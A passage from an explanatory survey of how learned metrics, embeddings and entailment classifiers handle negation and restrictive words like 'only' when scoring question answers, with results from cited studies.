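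These counts overstate the number of misleading summaries, because a broad conclusion can be justified. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with the original wording and did not assess whether the evidence supported the broader claim. *Generics in science communication* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3.1 often defended broad readings by citing related findings or scientific consensus, which is sometimes reasonable. The paper also warns that chatbots may summarise results more broadly than the scientists behind them would accept.

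The models in the 2025 study are also old by now, and summaries differ from answers to specific questions. For example, "Dulaglutide" would be a good answer to "Which drug did the trial test?" without the qualifiers.

### Can language models interpret restrictions?

A model that drops a restriction when writing might still understand it when reading. Mikami and Yanaka (2026), in *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*, tested this with FoNLI, a dataset of 5,737 sentence pairs. Each pair contains a focus particle, such as the Japanese equivalent of "only", "also" or "even". The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

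The researchers added new types of problem to an existing Japanese dataset. They then used GPT-5.1 to create variants with different names, nouns and verbs, and three native speakers checked a sample from each group.

Japanese sentences with *shika* ("only") are particularly difficult for any method based on similar wording, because *shika* requires a negative verb. One way to say "Only Taro came" is *Taro-shika ko-nakatta*. Changing a single particle gives *Taro-wa ko-nakatta*, which contradicts it, since it means "Taro did not come". "Only Taro came" can also be *Taro-dake ki-ta*, with a different word for "only" and a positive verb. If a program splits each sentence into a name, a particle and a verb, the *shika* sentence has a token F1 of 0.67 with its contradiction and 0.33 with its paraphrase.

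The table shows how often each model chose the right label without seeing any examples. The last column covers 1,057 problems that depend on a presupposition. For example, "Taro also came" presupposes that somebody else came.

| Model | All problems | Presupposition problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.1% | 41.5% |
| LLM-jp-4-8B-Instruct | 82.9% | 34.0% |
| LLM-jp-4-8B-Thinking | 79.4% | 30.6% |
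| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.2% | 37.6% |
| Swallow-3.1-8B | 72.1% | 59.5% |
| Swallow-3.1-70B | 70.3% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.2% | 53.6% |

The LLM-jp models were trained on a large Japanese collection from the start, while the Swallow models are versions of Llama with extra training on Japanese. On pairs like the two sentences about Taro, the larger models and the LLM-jp models were generally right, but smaller ones often failed. Most models did better when given one solved problem of the same type. For example, Swallow-3.1-70B's overall accuracy rose from 70.3% to 97.6%.

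The low scores in the last column mostly concern "also" and "even", not "only". GPT-5.2 was right on 83.0% of the presupposition problems with *dake* and 54.2% of those with *shika*. In one type of problem, the first sentence is "Perhaps only Ichiro came as a customer", and the expected conclusion is that Ichiro definitely came. LLM-jp-4-8B-Thinking treated his coming as merely possible. Linguists who think "only" entails its first claim would probably agree, so some of these errors may reflect a real dispute, but the native speakers' judgements support the expected answers.

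The models were usually less confident when they were wrong, but not always. Mikami and Yanaka examined errors to which three models had assigned a probability above 0.95: 262 for Swallow-3.1-8B, 96 for Swallow-3.1-70B and 214 for LLM-jp-4-8B-Instruct. More than 60% of these errors involved presuppositions or pairs of similar-looking sentences where the second did not follow from the first. For the last two models, the share was over 90%. A scorer that sent only its uncertain cases to a human would miss these errors.

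A similar pattern appears in the vectors (lists of numbers) that five models used internally to represent 328 sentences with *shika*. On average, every model placed sentences like "Only Taro came" slightly closer to "Taro did not come" than to the other way of saying "Only Taro came". The differences in similarity were small, from 0.003 to 0.028 on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, but a scorer that relied on these similarities would tend to score the contradiction above the paraphrase.

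English poses its own difficulty because the same word can restrict one sentence and do something else in another. In *Is It JUST Semantics?*, Sheffield, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models on "just". In "Betsy just eats chicken nuggets", it can mean that she eats nothing else. In "My brother just flew in to town", it means "recently", and in "This pumpkin bisque is just delicious!" it adds emphasis. Deleting "just" therefore removes a restriction from the first sentence but not from the third.

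The models had to choose among six meanings, with definitions and examples in the prompt. On 90 sentences that a linguist had written to be unambiguous, all but the smallest model did much better than the 16.7% expected by chance. On sentences from film subtitles, accuracy fell by 24 percentage points on average. Even with the two preceding lines of dialogue, the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, did no better than always choosing the most common meaning, which would be right 40.3% of the time.

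Some subtitles are ambiguous even to people. "I just saw Nancy" could mean that the speaker saw her recently or saw nobody else. Naming a word's meaning is also harder than understanding a sentence that contains it, so the test may underestimate the models. Still, the test suggests that a scorer can't simply keep a list of restrictive words and lower the score whenever one disappears.

### Do scorers notice a changed restriction?

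Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of scorers in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They used seven language models, mostly small or inexpensive, to judge whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. They made small edits that strengthened a claim, such as changing "in this basin" to "in all basins", and three people checked that each edit changed the meaning. They also made harmless edits to formatting, style and word order, and set each judge's threshold so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after these harmless edits.

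| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | 37.9% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Harmless edits | 5.5% |

The judges changed their verdicts more often after a changed restriction than after a harmless edit, but they missed more than half of the changed restrictions. Across all the edits that changed the meaning, the best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict in 56.1% of cases and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, in 9.3%. Chen and colleagues also suggest why asking for accuracy might lead models to broaden scientific claims, though they did not run that experiment. A model may treat the request as a demand to sound certain and remove hedges and conditions.

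None of their edits added or removed "only". They all strengthened a claim, whereas removing "only" weakens it. The judges also compared claims with evidence, rather than candidate answers with a reference answer.

No published test seems to examine how learned metrics or model judges score answers that are identical except for the word "only". Such a test would need to vary the question as well as the answer. For "May the drug be given to children at home?", a good scorer should give the answer without "only" a much lower score than the answer with it. For "Where may the drug be given to children?", the two scores should be almost the same.

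## Neural metrics of similarity and correctness

Overlap scores are too low for good paraphrases because they count "doctor" and "physician" as unrelated words. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers developed several learned metrics, which use a trained neural network instead of counting shared words. Most of them use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that is very small by 2026 standards. These metrics give high scores to many paraphrases that overlap scores miss, but for several of them, adding "not" to an answer barely changes the score.

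### How BERTScore matches words

Tianyi Zhang and colleagues proposed BERTScore in 2019. It calculates precision, recall and F1 much as token F1 does, but gives partial credit for similar words:

1. A model such as BERT reads each answer and represents every word as a vector of several hundred numbers, which depend on the word and the rest of the sentence.
2. The program compares every candidate word with every reference word using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
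3. Each candidate word receives its highest similarity to any reference word. The average of these figures is precision.
4. Each reference word receives its highest similarity to any candidate word. The average of these figures is recall.
5. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Suppose the reference is "Aspirin was safe". The similarities in this example are made up to show the arithmetic. "Harmless" has a similarity of 0.85 to "safe", and "not" has a similarity of 0.60 to the closest word in the reference. Words that occur in both answers score slightly below 1 because their contexts differ.

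| Candidate answer | Precision | Recall | BERTScore | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin was harmless | (0.97 + 0.97 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Aspirin was not safe | (0.96 + 0.96 + 0.96 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The paraphrase scores much higher with BERTScore, because "harmless" gets most of the credit for "safe". The reversed answer also scores higher, because every candidate word gets credit for its closest match in the reference. Even "not" scores 0.60, although nothing in the reference corresponds to it. BERTScore can therefore penalise an inserted "not" even less than token F1 does.

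BERT's vector for "safe" changes little after "not", although it could change sharply, since BERT computes it from the whole sentence. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, cite a 2020 experiment by Allyson Ettinger in which BERT completed sentences about what something is or is not. In both cases BERT filled in the category the thing belongs to, as if "not" were missing.

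### Learning from human ratings

Unlike BERTScore, BLEURT, which Thibault Sellam and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns from human ratings. BERT processes the reference and candidate together, without the question, and a final layer produces a single score. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this score and a human rating. BLEURT was trained first on altered Wikipedia sentences and then on ratings of machine translations.

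Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020), in *MOCHA*, built a similar metric for question answering. They collected human scores for 40,000 candidate answers from six datasets, four with free-form answers, including NarrativeQA, and two with span answers. The candidates came from question-answering systems and from backtranslation, which rewords a reference by translating it into another language and back. Raters scored from 1 to 5 how closely each candidate captured the information in the reference. Their agreement averaged 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha. Collecting the scores cost about $6,000.

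The resulting metric, LERC, takes the passage and question as input along with the two answers. Chen and colleagues first trained it on pairs of answer options from four multiple-choice datasets to predict whether one or both were correct. They then trained it on the ratings from five datasets and tested it on the sixth to see how it would perform on a new kind of question.

Bulian and colleagues trained a third metric, BEM (BERT matching), on 9,090 of their answer-equivalence ratings. It takes the candidate, the reference and the question, and predicts whether the candidate can replace the reference. Like answer equivalence, BEM is asymmetric.

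### How well the scores match human ratings

The table gives each metric's average correlation with the human scores in MOCHA's test data. The column for all six datasets comes from the paper, and the other two columns are averages of the paper's results for individual datasets.

| Metric | Four free-form datasets | Two span datasets | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
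| METEOR | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| BERTScore | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| BERT trained on sentence similarity | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| LERC | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

BERTScore did worse overall than BLEU-1, which only counts matching words. It did worst on the span datasets and on a set of questions about everyday stories. In Quoref, one of the span datasets, references average 2.3 words and candidates 8.2. Most candidate words have no counterpart in the reference, and the partial credit they earn may hide whether the right name is present.

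Training on human ratings helped much more than using vectors alone. The fifth metric in the table is a BERT model trained on people's similarity ratings of ordinary sentence pairs. Although it was not trained on questions, it beat every other metric except LERC, which it matched on span answers. LERC improved further when its training included ratings from the dataset under test. On the development data for the everyday stories, its correlation rose from 0.67 to 0.82.

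The question and passage helped LERC surprisingly little. Without the multiple-choice practice, a version that read only the two answers had an average correlation of 0.742 on the development data. Adding the question lowered this to 0.723, and adding the passage as well gave 0.726. The full metric, which included the practice, reached 0.755. Chen and colleagues suggest that LERC may have learned to ignore the passage because few candidate answers required it.

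BEM shows a similar pattern. On answers from XLNet, it agreed with the human raters 89.3% of the time when given only the two answers. Adding the question raised agreement to 90.7%, but adding the passage as well lowered it to 89.5%. Few of BEM's training examples required the passage, and the extra text may have interfered. Both metrics therefore work mostly by comparing two answers.

### What LERC gains and what it still misses

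Chen and colleagues examined the 40 development examples on which LERC and BLEU-1 disagreed most, ten from each free-form dataset. In 37 of them, BLEU-1 scored a paraphrase too low. For example, "thankful" scored 0 on BLEU-1 when the reference was "grateful", while LERC and the human raters both gave it 5 out of 5. In the other three, LERC scored the answer too high. For example, it gave full marks to "19" when someone's age was 18, probably because the two numbers have similar vectors.

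This comparison can't show how often LERC gives high scores to answers with reversed meanings. The sample includes only examples where the LERC and BLEU-1 scores differ, so it leaves out any long answer with an added "not" that both metrics score highly.

In a separate check of LERC's 40 largest errors against human ratings, 35% were failures to recognise a paraphrase, such as "She was an escort" for "Prostitution". In 15%, the candidate answer meant the opposite of the reference. For example, LERC gave 4.32 out of 5 to "kind" as a description of a woman who poisoned a dog, when the reference answer was "mean". Another 22.5% of the errors involved answers that could only be judged with information from the passage, such as the fact that the "gypsy kid" in the candidate was the Pablo named in the reference.

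Chen and colleagues wrote 200 minimal pairs to test for such weaknesses, 50 for each free-form dataset. The two candidate answers in a pair differ in one respect, such as a negation, a word's meaning or who did what to whom. A metric passes if it gives the better answer the higher score, and a tie counts as half a pass.

In the negation example, Skylar told Quinn's friend a secret that Quinn wanted to keep hidden. The question is what Quinn will want to do next, and the reference answer is "be angry". People rated "Quinn will be mad at Skylar" 5 out of 5 and "Quinn will not be mad at Skylar" 1 out of 5.

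BLEU-1 ranks the correct answer higher here, but only because it is shorter. Both candidates share only the word "be" with the reference. The correct one has six words and scores 1/6, while the reversed one has seven and scores 1/7. If the correct answer had contained the "not" instead, BLEU-1 would have scored the wrong one higher.

Across all 200 pairs, BLEU-1 scored the better candidate higher 53.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 54% for ROUGE-L, 58% for METEOR, 66% for BERTScore and 80.3% for LERC. These figures are calculated from the paper's results for its four datasets, because the averages it prints for ROUGE-L (61.2%) and METEOR (54%) do not match those results. The paper does not break down the results by type of difference, so LERC's accuracy on negation alone could be higher or lower than 80%.

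### BEM and answer equivalence

BEM did much better than the other metrics at predicting whether human raters would call two span answers equivalent. In the table, "tuned" means that Bulian and colleagues chose the pass mark that worked best on the training data.

| Metric | Agreement with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% |
| BERTScore, tuned | 70.9% |
| BLEURT | 73.0% |
| Token F1, pass mark 0.5 | 76.0% |
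| LERC, tuned | 80.7% |
| Token F1, tuned | 82.9% |
| BEM | 89.7% |

With a well-chosen threshold, token F1 was more accurate than BERTScore, BLEURT or LERC. A neural metric is therefore not necessarily better, especially for span answers, where shared words are already good evidence. BEM had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of ratings and answers as those in the test. Making it symmetric lowered its agreement to 84.6%, so part of its lead came from treating the two answers differently.

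BEM also depends less than F1 on extra references. With one reference per question instead of all of them, its estimates of the three systems' scores fell by about 4 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for F1. With all the references, its estimates were within 1.4 points of the human ratings.

However, BEM exaggerated the gap between the two strongest systems, Luke and XLNet, even more than F1 did. It put Luke 1.03 points ahead, while the human ratings put it 0.09 ahead. A metric can judge more answers correctly than another and still exaggerate a small difference between systems if its errors favour one system.

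BEM was also trained only on answers copied from text, so its accuracy on free-form answers is less certain. Bulian and colleagues found that BEM agreed with their own verdicts on 87% of 300 answers to NQ-Open questions, but the system that produced those answers also copied them from text. In a small experiment with systems that write their own answers, BEM generally accepted added details such as a middle name or a more precise date. BEM cannot check these details, which the systems may have invented.

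### Testing metrics with one error at a time

DEMETR, which Karpinska and colleagues built in 2022, gives a more detailed picture of negation. It is a set of translations with small, controlled errors. They machine-translated 100 sentences from each of ten languages into English, checked the results, and then made copies of each translation with one error per copy, about 31,000 examples in total. The 35 types of change range from a missing full stop to a reversed meaning. For example, one antonym error changes "relieve the pain" to "relieve the pleasure".

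A metric passes an item if it scores the original translation above the damaged copy. On the errors that Karpinska and colleagues called critical, which include negations and antonyms, BLEU passed 80.3% of the time, BERTScore 98.1%, and BLEURT-20 (a later version of BLEURT) 98.8%.

These high figures are limited evidence that the metrics can score free-form answers. A metric can pass by scoring the altered sentence only slightly lower, and the two sentences in each comparison are nearly identical. Scoring free-form answers is harder because the metric must rate a correct answer in new words above one that copies the reference's wording but reverses its meaning, and DEMETR does not include that comparison.

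Karpinska and colleagues also measured how far each score fell. Their sensitivity ratio compares the drop caused by an error with the drop caused by replacing the whole translation with an empty one:

> (score of original − score of damaged copy) / (score of original − score of empty translation)

For example, if the original scores 0.80, the negated copy 0.71 and an empty translation 0.20, the ratio is (0.80 − 0.71) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 0.15. This is BLEURT-20's average for negation, slightly below the 0.17 for repeating the last word of a sentence four times.

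Of the learned metrics tested, BERTScore was the most sensitive to negation, but its ratio was only 0.21. Lowercasing the whole sentence, which doesn't change its meaning, gave 0.33. Wrong numbers gave only 0.04.

Learned metrics also lack the transparency of overlap scores. Karpinska and colleagues give this as a major reason some translation researchers avoid learned metrics.

### Training a metric on negated sentences

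Anschütz and colleagues tried to fix this weakness with better training data. Their dataset, CANNOT, contains 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them negated and half paraphrased. Most of the negated pairs consist of a Wikipedia claim and a false version of it, which often uses "not" or an antonym. For others, the researchers wrote a program that adds or removes a negation at the verb, turning "I enjoyed it so much" into "I did not enjoy it so much". A language model wrote the paraphrases.

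Each negated pair has a target score of 0 and each paraphrase a target of 1. The researchers added 9,264 human-rated translations so that the metric would still detect other errors. They trained NegBLEURT on this mixture, starting from a very small version of BLEURT. They also trained MPNet, a model that represents a whole sentence as one vector, and used cosine similarity as its score.

The table shows the sensitivity ratios on DEMETR:

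| Error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet before | MPNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Adjective or adverb removed | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Misspelling | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

NegBLEURT's score falls almost as far for a negation as for an empty translation. The rise from 0.15 to 0.93 partly compares different models, because BLEURT-20 is much larger than the model NegBLEURT started from. The two MPNet columns compare the same model before and after training, and they show that the training data made a large difference.

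Variety in the data mattered as well as quantity. Without the Wikipedia pairs, which make up most of the dataset, NegBLEURT's sensitivity to negation fell to 0.35 and its sensitivity to antonyms to 0.10. Without just 281 examples drawn from a specialised negation test, its sensitivity to negation also fell, to 0.74.

The repair has drawbacks. NegBLEURT's scores hardly change when the words of a sentence are shuffled, though some of this may come from its small starting model. MPNet became worse at search. Its average score on 20 retrieval tests fell from 43.1 to 36.1, and its score on one that involves finding evidence about scientific claims fell from 65.6 to 30.8. A search engine should often find texts that contradict a claim as well as texts that support it, so training a model to separate the two can make its search results worse.

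NegBLEURT also has no access to the question, so it cannot reliably compare a full sentence with a bare "yes" or "no".

### Negation in newer text embeddings

Text embeddings, which are sentence vectors like MPNet's, have improved a great deal since 2023. Search systems use them to find relevant documents, and some developers score answers by the cosine similarity between an answer's embedding and the reference's. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tests whether the newer models handle negation better.

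In one example, people had rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. In eight of nine embedding models, the first sentence was closer to its negation than to this near-paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. The similarities to the negation ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. The example also shows the limits of general similarity ratings, because replacing "DNA" with "study" would change the answer to the question "What may help fight obesity?"

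Over a larger set of sentences, eight newer models preferred the paraphrase to the negation 77.3% of the time on average, compared with 72.6% for two older ones. A harder test, SemAntoNeg, combines negations with antonyms, so the correct paraphrase of "safe" might be "not dangerous". Choosing among three sentences, the older models scored 33.3%, no better than guessing, and the newer ones 58.6%. The best result, 81.8%, came from a model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. Another model of about the same size scored only 58.5%, so size alone does not solve the problem.

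The vectors contain information about negation, but cosine similarity gives it little weight. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), a study of models that match images with text, found that adding "not" moved a text vector by 31% of its length, in a broadly similar direction for different concepts. If the vectors with and without "not" are equally long, their cosine similarity is still about 0.95, because similarity falls with the square of the shift (1 − 0.31² / 2 ≈ 0.95).

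Cao used this hidden information without retraining the models. Cosine similarity adds up one product for each number in the vectors, so it is possible to measure how much each position helps to separate paraphrases from negations. If v is a position's average contribution over a set of training examples, its new weight is proportional to:

> e^(a × v)

A larger value of a gives more weight to the positions that separate the two. With 200 training examples, this reweighting raised the newer models' average on SemAntoNeg from 59.2% to 73.7%, and the best model's score from 81.8% to 87.4%. A version of the method raised accuracy on simple negations by 4.7 percentage points but lowered the correlation with general similarity ratings by about one point. Cao recommends the new weights only for tasks that involve negation, because other tasks depend more on the topic.

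The problem persisted in audio models in 2026. *The Sound of Absence*, a July 2026 study of models that match sounds with descriptions, found that a negated description was at least as close to its positive version as to a paraphrase. The models were better at capturing which sounds a description mentioned than which of those sounds it excluded. When asked for audio without a certain sound, they still tended to rank recordings that contained it higher. This is only indirect evidence about scoring answers, but the failure resembles that of token F1, which cannot detect which word a "not" applies to.

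### Why restrictions are harder to repair

Training on negated sentences made the metrics only slightly more sensitive to omitted words. The ratio for a missing adjective or adverb was 0.05 for BLEURT-20 and 0.07 for NegBLEURT, and MPNet's rose from 0.02 to 0.04. Grammar programs often label "only" as an adverb, so DEMETR's omissions may include it, but the results give one average for the whole category. The paper's example removes "closely" from "Rangers closely monitor shooters", which loses a detail without changing who may do what.

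A low average is therefore partly appropriate. A metric that heavily penalized every missing adverb would reject many good answers. The penalty should be small for losing "closely" and large for losing "only" when the question depends on it.

BERTScore has no obvious way to make that distinction. In the drug example, the candidate without "only" matches nine of the reference's ten words, counting the article. Using the made-up similarities from the aspirin example (0.96 for shared words and 0.60 for the unmatched one), precision is 0.96, recall is 0.92 and the score is 0.94, the same as token F1.

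Developers could build a version of CANNOT for restrictions, but it would need to include questions, since a missing "only" matters for some questions but not others. Without the question, training would give NegBLEURT opposite target scores for the same pair of sentences, so it could only learn a score in between. BEM could in principle distinguish these cases, because its input includes the question and it was trained on ratings that take the question into account. But including the question improved its accuracy by only 1.4 points, and its results do not show how it handles restrictions.

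The closest attempt to go beyond negation concerns hedges, words such as "may" that weaken a claim. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes a version of MPNet trained on sets of three sentences that a language model wrote to contrast plain, hedged and negated statements. The study found that the variety of examples mattered more than their number.

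## Testing whether one answer entails or contradicts the other

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier labels a pair of statements by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Testing entailment in each direction separately can show that an answer with "only" makes a stronger claim than the same answer without it. Most similarity metrics can't show this, because they give a pair of answers the same score whichever one is the reference.

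### Turning answers into statements

An entailment classifier needs full statements, but many answers are only a word or two long. In *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021) trained a language model to combine a question and its answer into one sentence. For example, "Who plays the bad guy in the Good Place?" and "Ted Danson" become "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place."

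Combining the question and answer into a full statement helps with bare yes-or-no answers. If the question is whether Nikola Tesla graduated, the reference "no" becomes "Tesla did not graduate from the university", which a classifier can compare with the answer "He never graduated from the university".

The conversion can fail if the answer is the wrong type. When a system answered "Mike Pence" to "How old is the vice president of the United States?", the result was "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", which has nothing to do with age.

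### Which direction catches which error

The table shows the relation that each edit produces:

| Edit | Reference | Candidate | Does the reference entail the candidate? | Does the candidate entail the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The drug may be given to children only in hospital. | Children may have the drug in hospital but nowhere else. | Yes | Yes |
| "Only" dropped | The drug may be given to children only in hospital. | The drug may be given to children in hospital. | Yes | No |
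| "Only" added | The drug may be given to children in hospital. | The drug may be given to children only in hospital. | No | Yes |
| "Not" added | The drug may be given to children in hospital. | The drug may not be given to children in hospital. | No (contradiction) | No (contradiction) |
| Place replaced | The drug may be given to children in hospital. | The drug may be given to children at home. | No (neutral) | No (neutral) |

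The last pair is neutral because both places could be allowed. If the reference said "only in hospital", the same candidate would contradict it.

Whether a scorer catches a changed "only" depends on which direction it tests:

| Accept the candidate if... | Paraphrase | "Only" dropped | "Only" added | "Not" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the reference entails it | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
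| it entails the reference | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| both are true | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| either is true | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |

Requiring each answer to entail the other catches every error here, but it also rejects good answers that add correct detail, such as the long answer about Warsaw's plants.

Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, used the most lenient rule, accepting an answer if it entailed the reference or the reference entailed it. They used GPT-3.5 to convert the answers and test them for entailment. Of about 15,000 answers to Natural Questions from five systems, 10,061 were equivalent to a reference, 514 contained more information, 1,000 contained less, and 3,470 had no entailment in either direction. In one example, the reference for where the body absorbs iron best was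 "in the duodenum", and a system answered "the small intestine". The duodenum is part of the small intestine, so the reference entails the answer, and a human rater had accepted it.

On ChatGPT's answers, this method agreed with human verdicts 88.9% of the time, compared with 80.3% for word matching and 72.8% for BERTScore. A second person agreed with the human verdicts 95.6% of the time. Rejecting the 1,000 less informative answers would have changed agreement by less than one percentage point for every system. But these were mostly short factual answers, where saying less usually means being a little vague. In the drug example, a rule that accepts less informative answers would accept the dangerous answer that leaves out "only".

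For yes-or-no questions, a scorer could instead compare each answer with the statement that the question asks about, which here is "The drug may be given to children at home." The reference answer contradicts this statement, and so does "No, only hospitals can give it to them." The answer without "only" neither entails nor contradicts the statement, so the scorer could reject that answer for leaving the question open.

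### Checking the source passage

An answer that adds an unsupported "only" still entails the reference answer, so a scorer that tests only for that entailment will accept it. To catch the error, the scorer must also check whether the source passage entails the answer.

The two checks roughly match Bulian and colleagues' definition of answer equivalence. A candidate that entails the reference leaves nothing out, and a candidate that the passage entails adds nothing unsupported. But the first check requires every detail in the reference, even those that don't matter to the question. If the question is "Where may the drug be given to children?", the check would still reject an answer that omits "only", although the omission hardly matters.

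Extra information can make people less likely to accept an answer. Yao and Barbosa compared answers that said more than the reference with answers equivalent to it, leaving out a system that copied its answers from text. On TriviaQA, the odds that people had accepted the more informative answers were 0.17 times the odds for the equivalent ones. On Natural Questions they were 1.35 times as high, so added detail is sometimes an improvement.

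Chen, Choi and Durrett tested answers against the passage. They rewrote the sentence containing the answer so that it made sense by itself, for instance by replacing "the series" with the series' name. They then used a classifier to test whether the rewritten sentence entailed the converted answer. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage cannot answer, the classifier rejected 78.5% of the answers to unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable ones. One unanswerable question was which naval base fell to the Normans. The system answered "Dyrrachium", but in the passage this base fell to the Byzantines, and the classifier rejected the answer.

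Chen and colleagues also examined 300 errors by a version with extra training on question-answering data. In 220 of them, it rejected an answer that was correct or acceptable. In 67 cases, the answer was right but the passage did not fully support it. For example, the sentence about Ted Danson says that he plays Michael but not that Michael is the bad guy. They argue that a verifier should reject such answers, since the user can't confirm them from the text. A scorer meant to measure only whether answers are correct should accept them. The conversion and rewriting steps caused only 18 of the errors.

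### The same edit inside and outside a negation

The effect of an edit also depends on the rest of the sentence. "The drug causes severe headaches" entails "The drug causes headaches". But "The drug does not cause severe headaches" does not entail "The drug does not cause headaches", which is a stronger claim that rules out mild headaches too. Token F1 is higher for the misleading omission (0.91) than for the harmless one (0.86) because the negated sentence is longer.

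MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, give rules for such cases. Natural logic works out what follows from a sentence's wording without translating it into formal logic. Their method has four steps:

1. Find a series of small edits that turns one sentence into the other.
2. Decide what each edit does by itself. Deleting a descriptive word usually makes a phrase more general ("red car" to "car"), and inserting one makes it more specific.
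3. Adjust for the surrounding words. "Not", "no" and "without" reverse the direction of entailment.
4. Combine the results of all the edits.

Two reversals of entailment cancel out. "Nobody can enter without pants" entails "Nobody can enter without clothes" because "nobody" and "without" each reverse the direction of entailment between "pants" and the more general "clothes".

"Every" and "all" also reverse the direction of entailment, but only in the phrase they introduce. "All patients in the trial recovered" therefore does not entail "All patients recovered", although the entailment would hold if both sentences began with "some".

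The rules also handle some paraphrases that contain a negation. Replacing "safe" with "dangerous" in "The drug is safe" gives a statement that can't be true if the original is. Adding "not" to that statement gives "The drug is not dangerous", which the original entails. But "The drug is not dangerous" doesn't entail "The drug is safe", because the rules allow a drug to be neither safe nor dangerous.

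MacCartney and Manning do not cover "only". Their default rule for deleting a word works in a plain sentence, since "only in hospital" entails "in hospital", but it fails inside a negation. Deleting "only" from "not only in hospital" leaves "not in hospital", and the rules predict that the shorter version entails the longer one. The two actually contradict each other, because "not only in hospital" still implies that hospital treatment is allowed. MacCartney and Manning describe the same problem with "admit", since "He didn't admit that he knew" still implies that he knew. They attribute this to presupposition, which survives negation, and leave it for future work.

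Their program, NatLog, solved 70% of the problems in FraCaS, a set of inference problems grouped by type, and missed only one of those about quantifiers. On longer and more natural texts, it chose correctly between two labels only 59% of the time. The method suits small edits better than free rewording, because combining many edits tends to leave the relation between the two texts undetermined.

### Shared words as a shortcut

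Most entailment tests now use trained classifiers, which may learn shortcuts instead of rules. One shortcut is to label a pair of sentences as entailment because they share many words. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues tested for this with HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but often does not follow from it. Classifiers trained on a standard collection of sentence pairs labelled most of the pairs as entailment even when the second sentence did not follow.

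A scorer with this weakness would make the same mistakes as token F1. To catch a missing "only", it has to classify "in hospital" as not entailing "only in hospital", even though all the other words match.

An added "not" may be easier to catch, partly because of another shortcut. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018 that negation words were especially common in training pairs labelled as contradictions. A classifier can therefore learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, which it probably can't do with "only". It would then correctly reject "not safe" as a paraphrase of "safe", but it might also wrongly reject "not dangerous".

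In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) found that entailment classifiers can do well even when shared words are misleading. They turned the classifiers into metrics by averaging the probabilities that each text entails the other. With a perfect classifier, a paraphrase would score 1, a text that adds "not" would score 0, and one that adds or drops "only" would score 0.5.

Each test item asked a metric to prefer a paraphrase of the reference to a near-copy with an error. For example, the reference was "Emerging economies will remain weak", the paraphrase replaced "economies" with "markets", and the near-copy replaced "will" with "won't". Token F1 is 0.80 for both. The table shows how often each metric preferred the paraphrase when the near-copy had an error of content, such as a wrong name, a wrong number or a negation:

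| Metric | Preferred the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 27.2% |
| ROUGE | 28.7% |
| BERTScore | 60.9% |
| BLEURT | 79.8% |
| Entailment, two classifiers | 92.1% and 92.3% |

The entailment metrics were also above 90% on negation alone. These classifiers therefore do not rely only on shared words, at least for the errors Chen and Eger tested. Those errors did not include changes to "only", and language models still mislabelled many of the Japanese pairs with focus particles in FoNLI.

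The entailment metrics were worse at rating real translations. Their correlation with human ratings of single sentences was about 0.45, compared with 0.62 for BERTScore and 0.71 for BLEURT. Combining the two approaches, with 20% of the weight on entailment and 80% on BERTScore, improved BERTScore's results on the edited sentences by about 24% and its correlation with human ratings by about 4%.

### Splitting answers into claims

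A long answer can be partly right, so some metrics split it into separate claims. *Factual Correctness* describes one such metric in Ragas, a toolkit for testing language-model applications. A language model splits both answers into claims, and an entailment test identifies which claims they share. The metric then calculates precision, recall and F1 as token F1 does, but counts claims instead of words.

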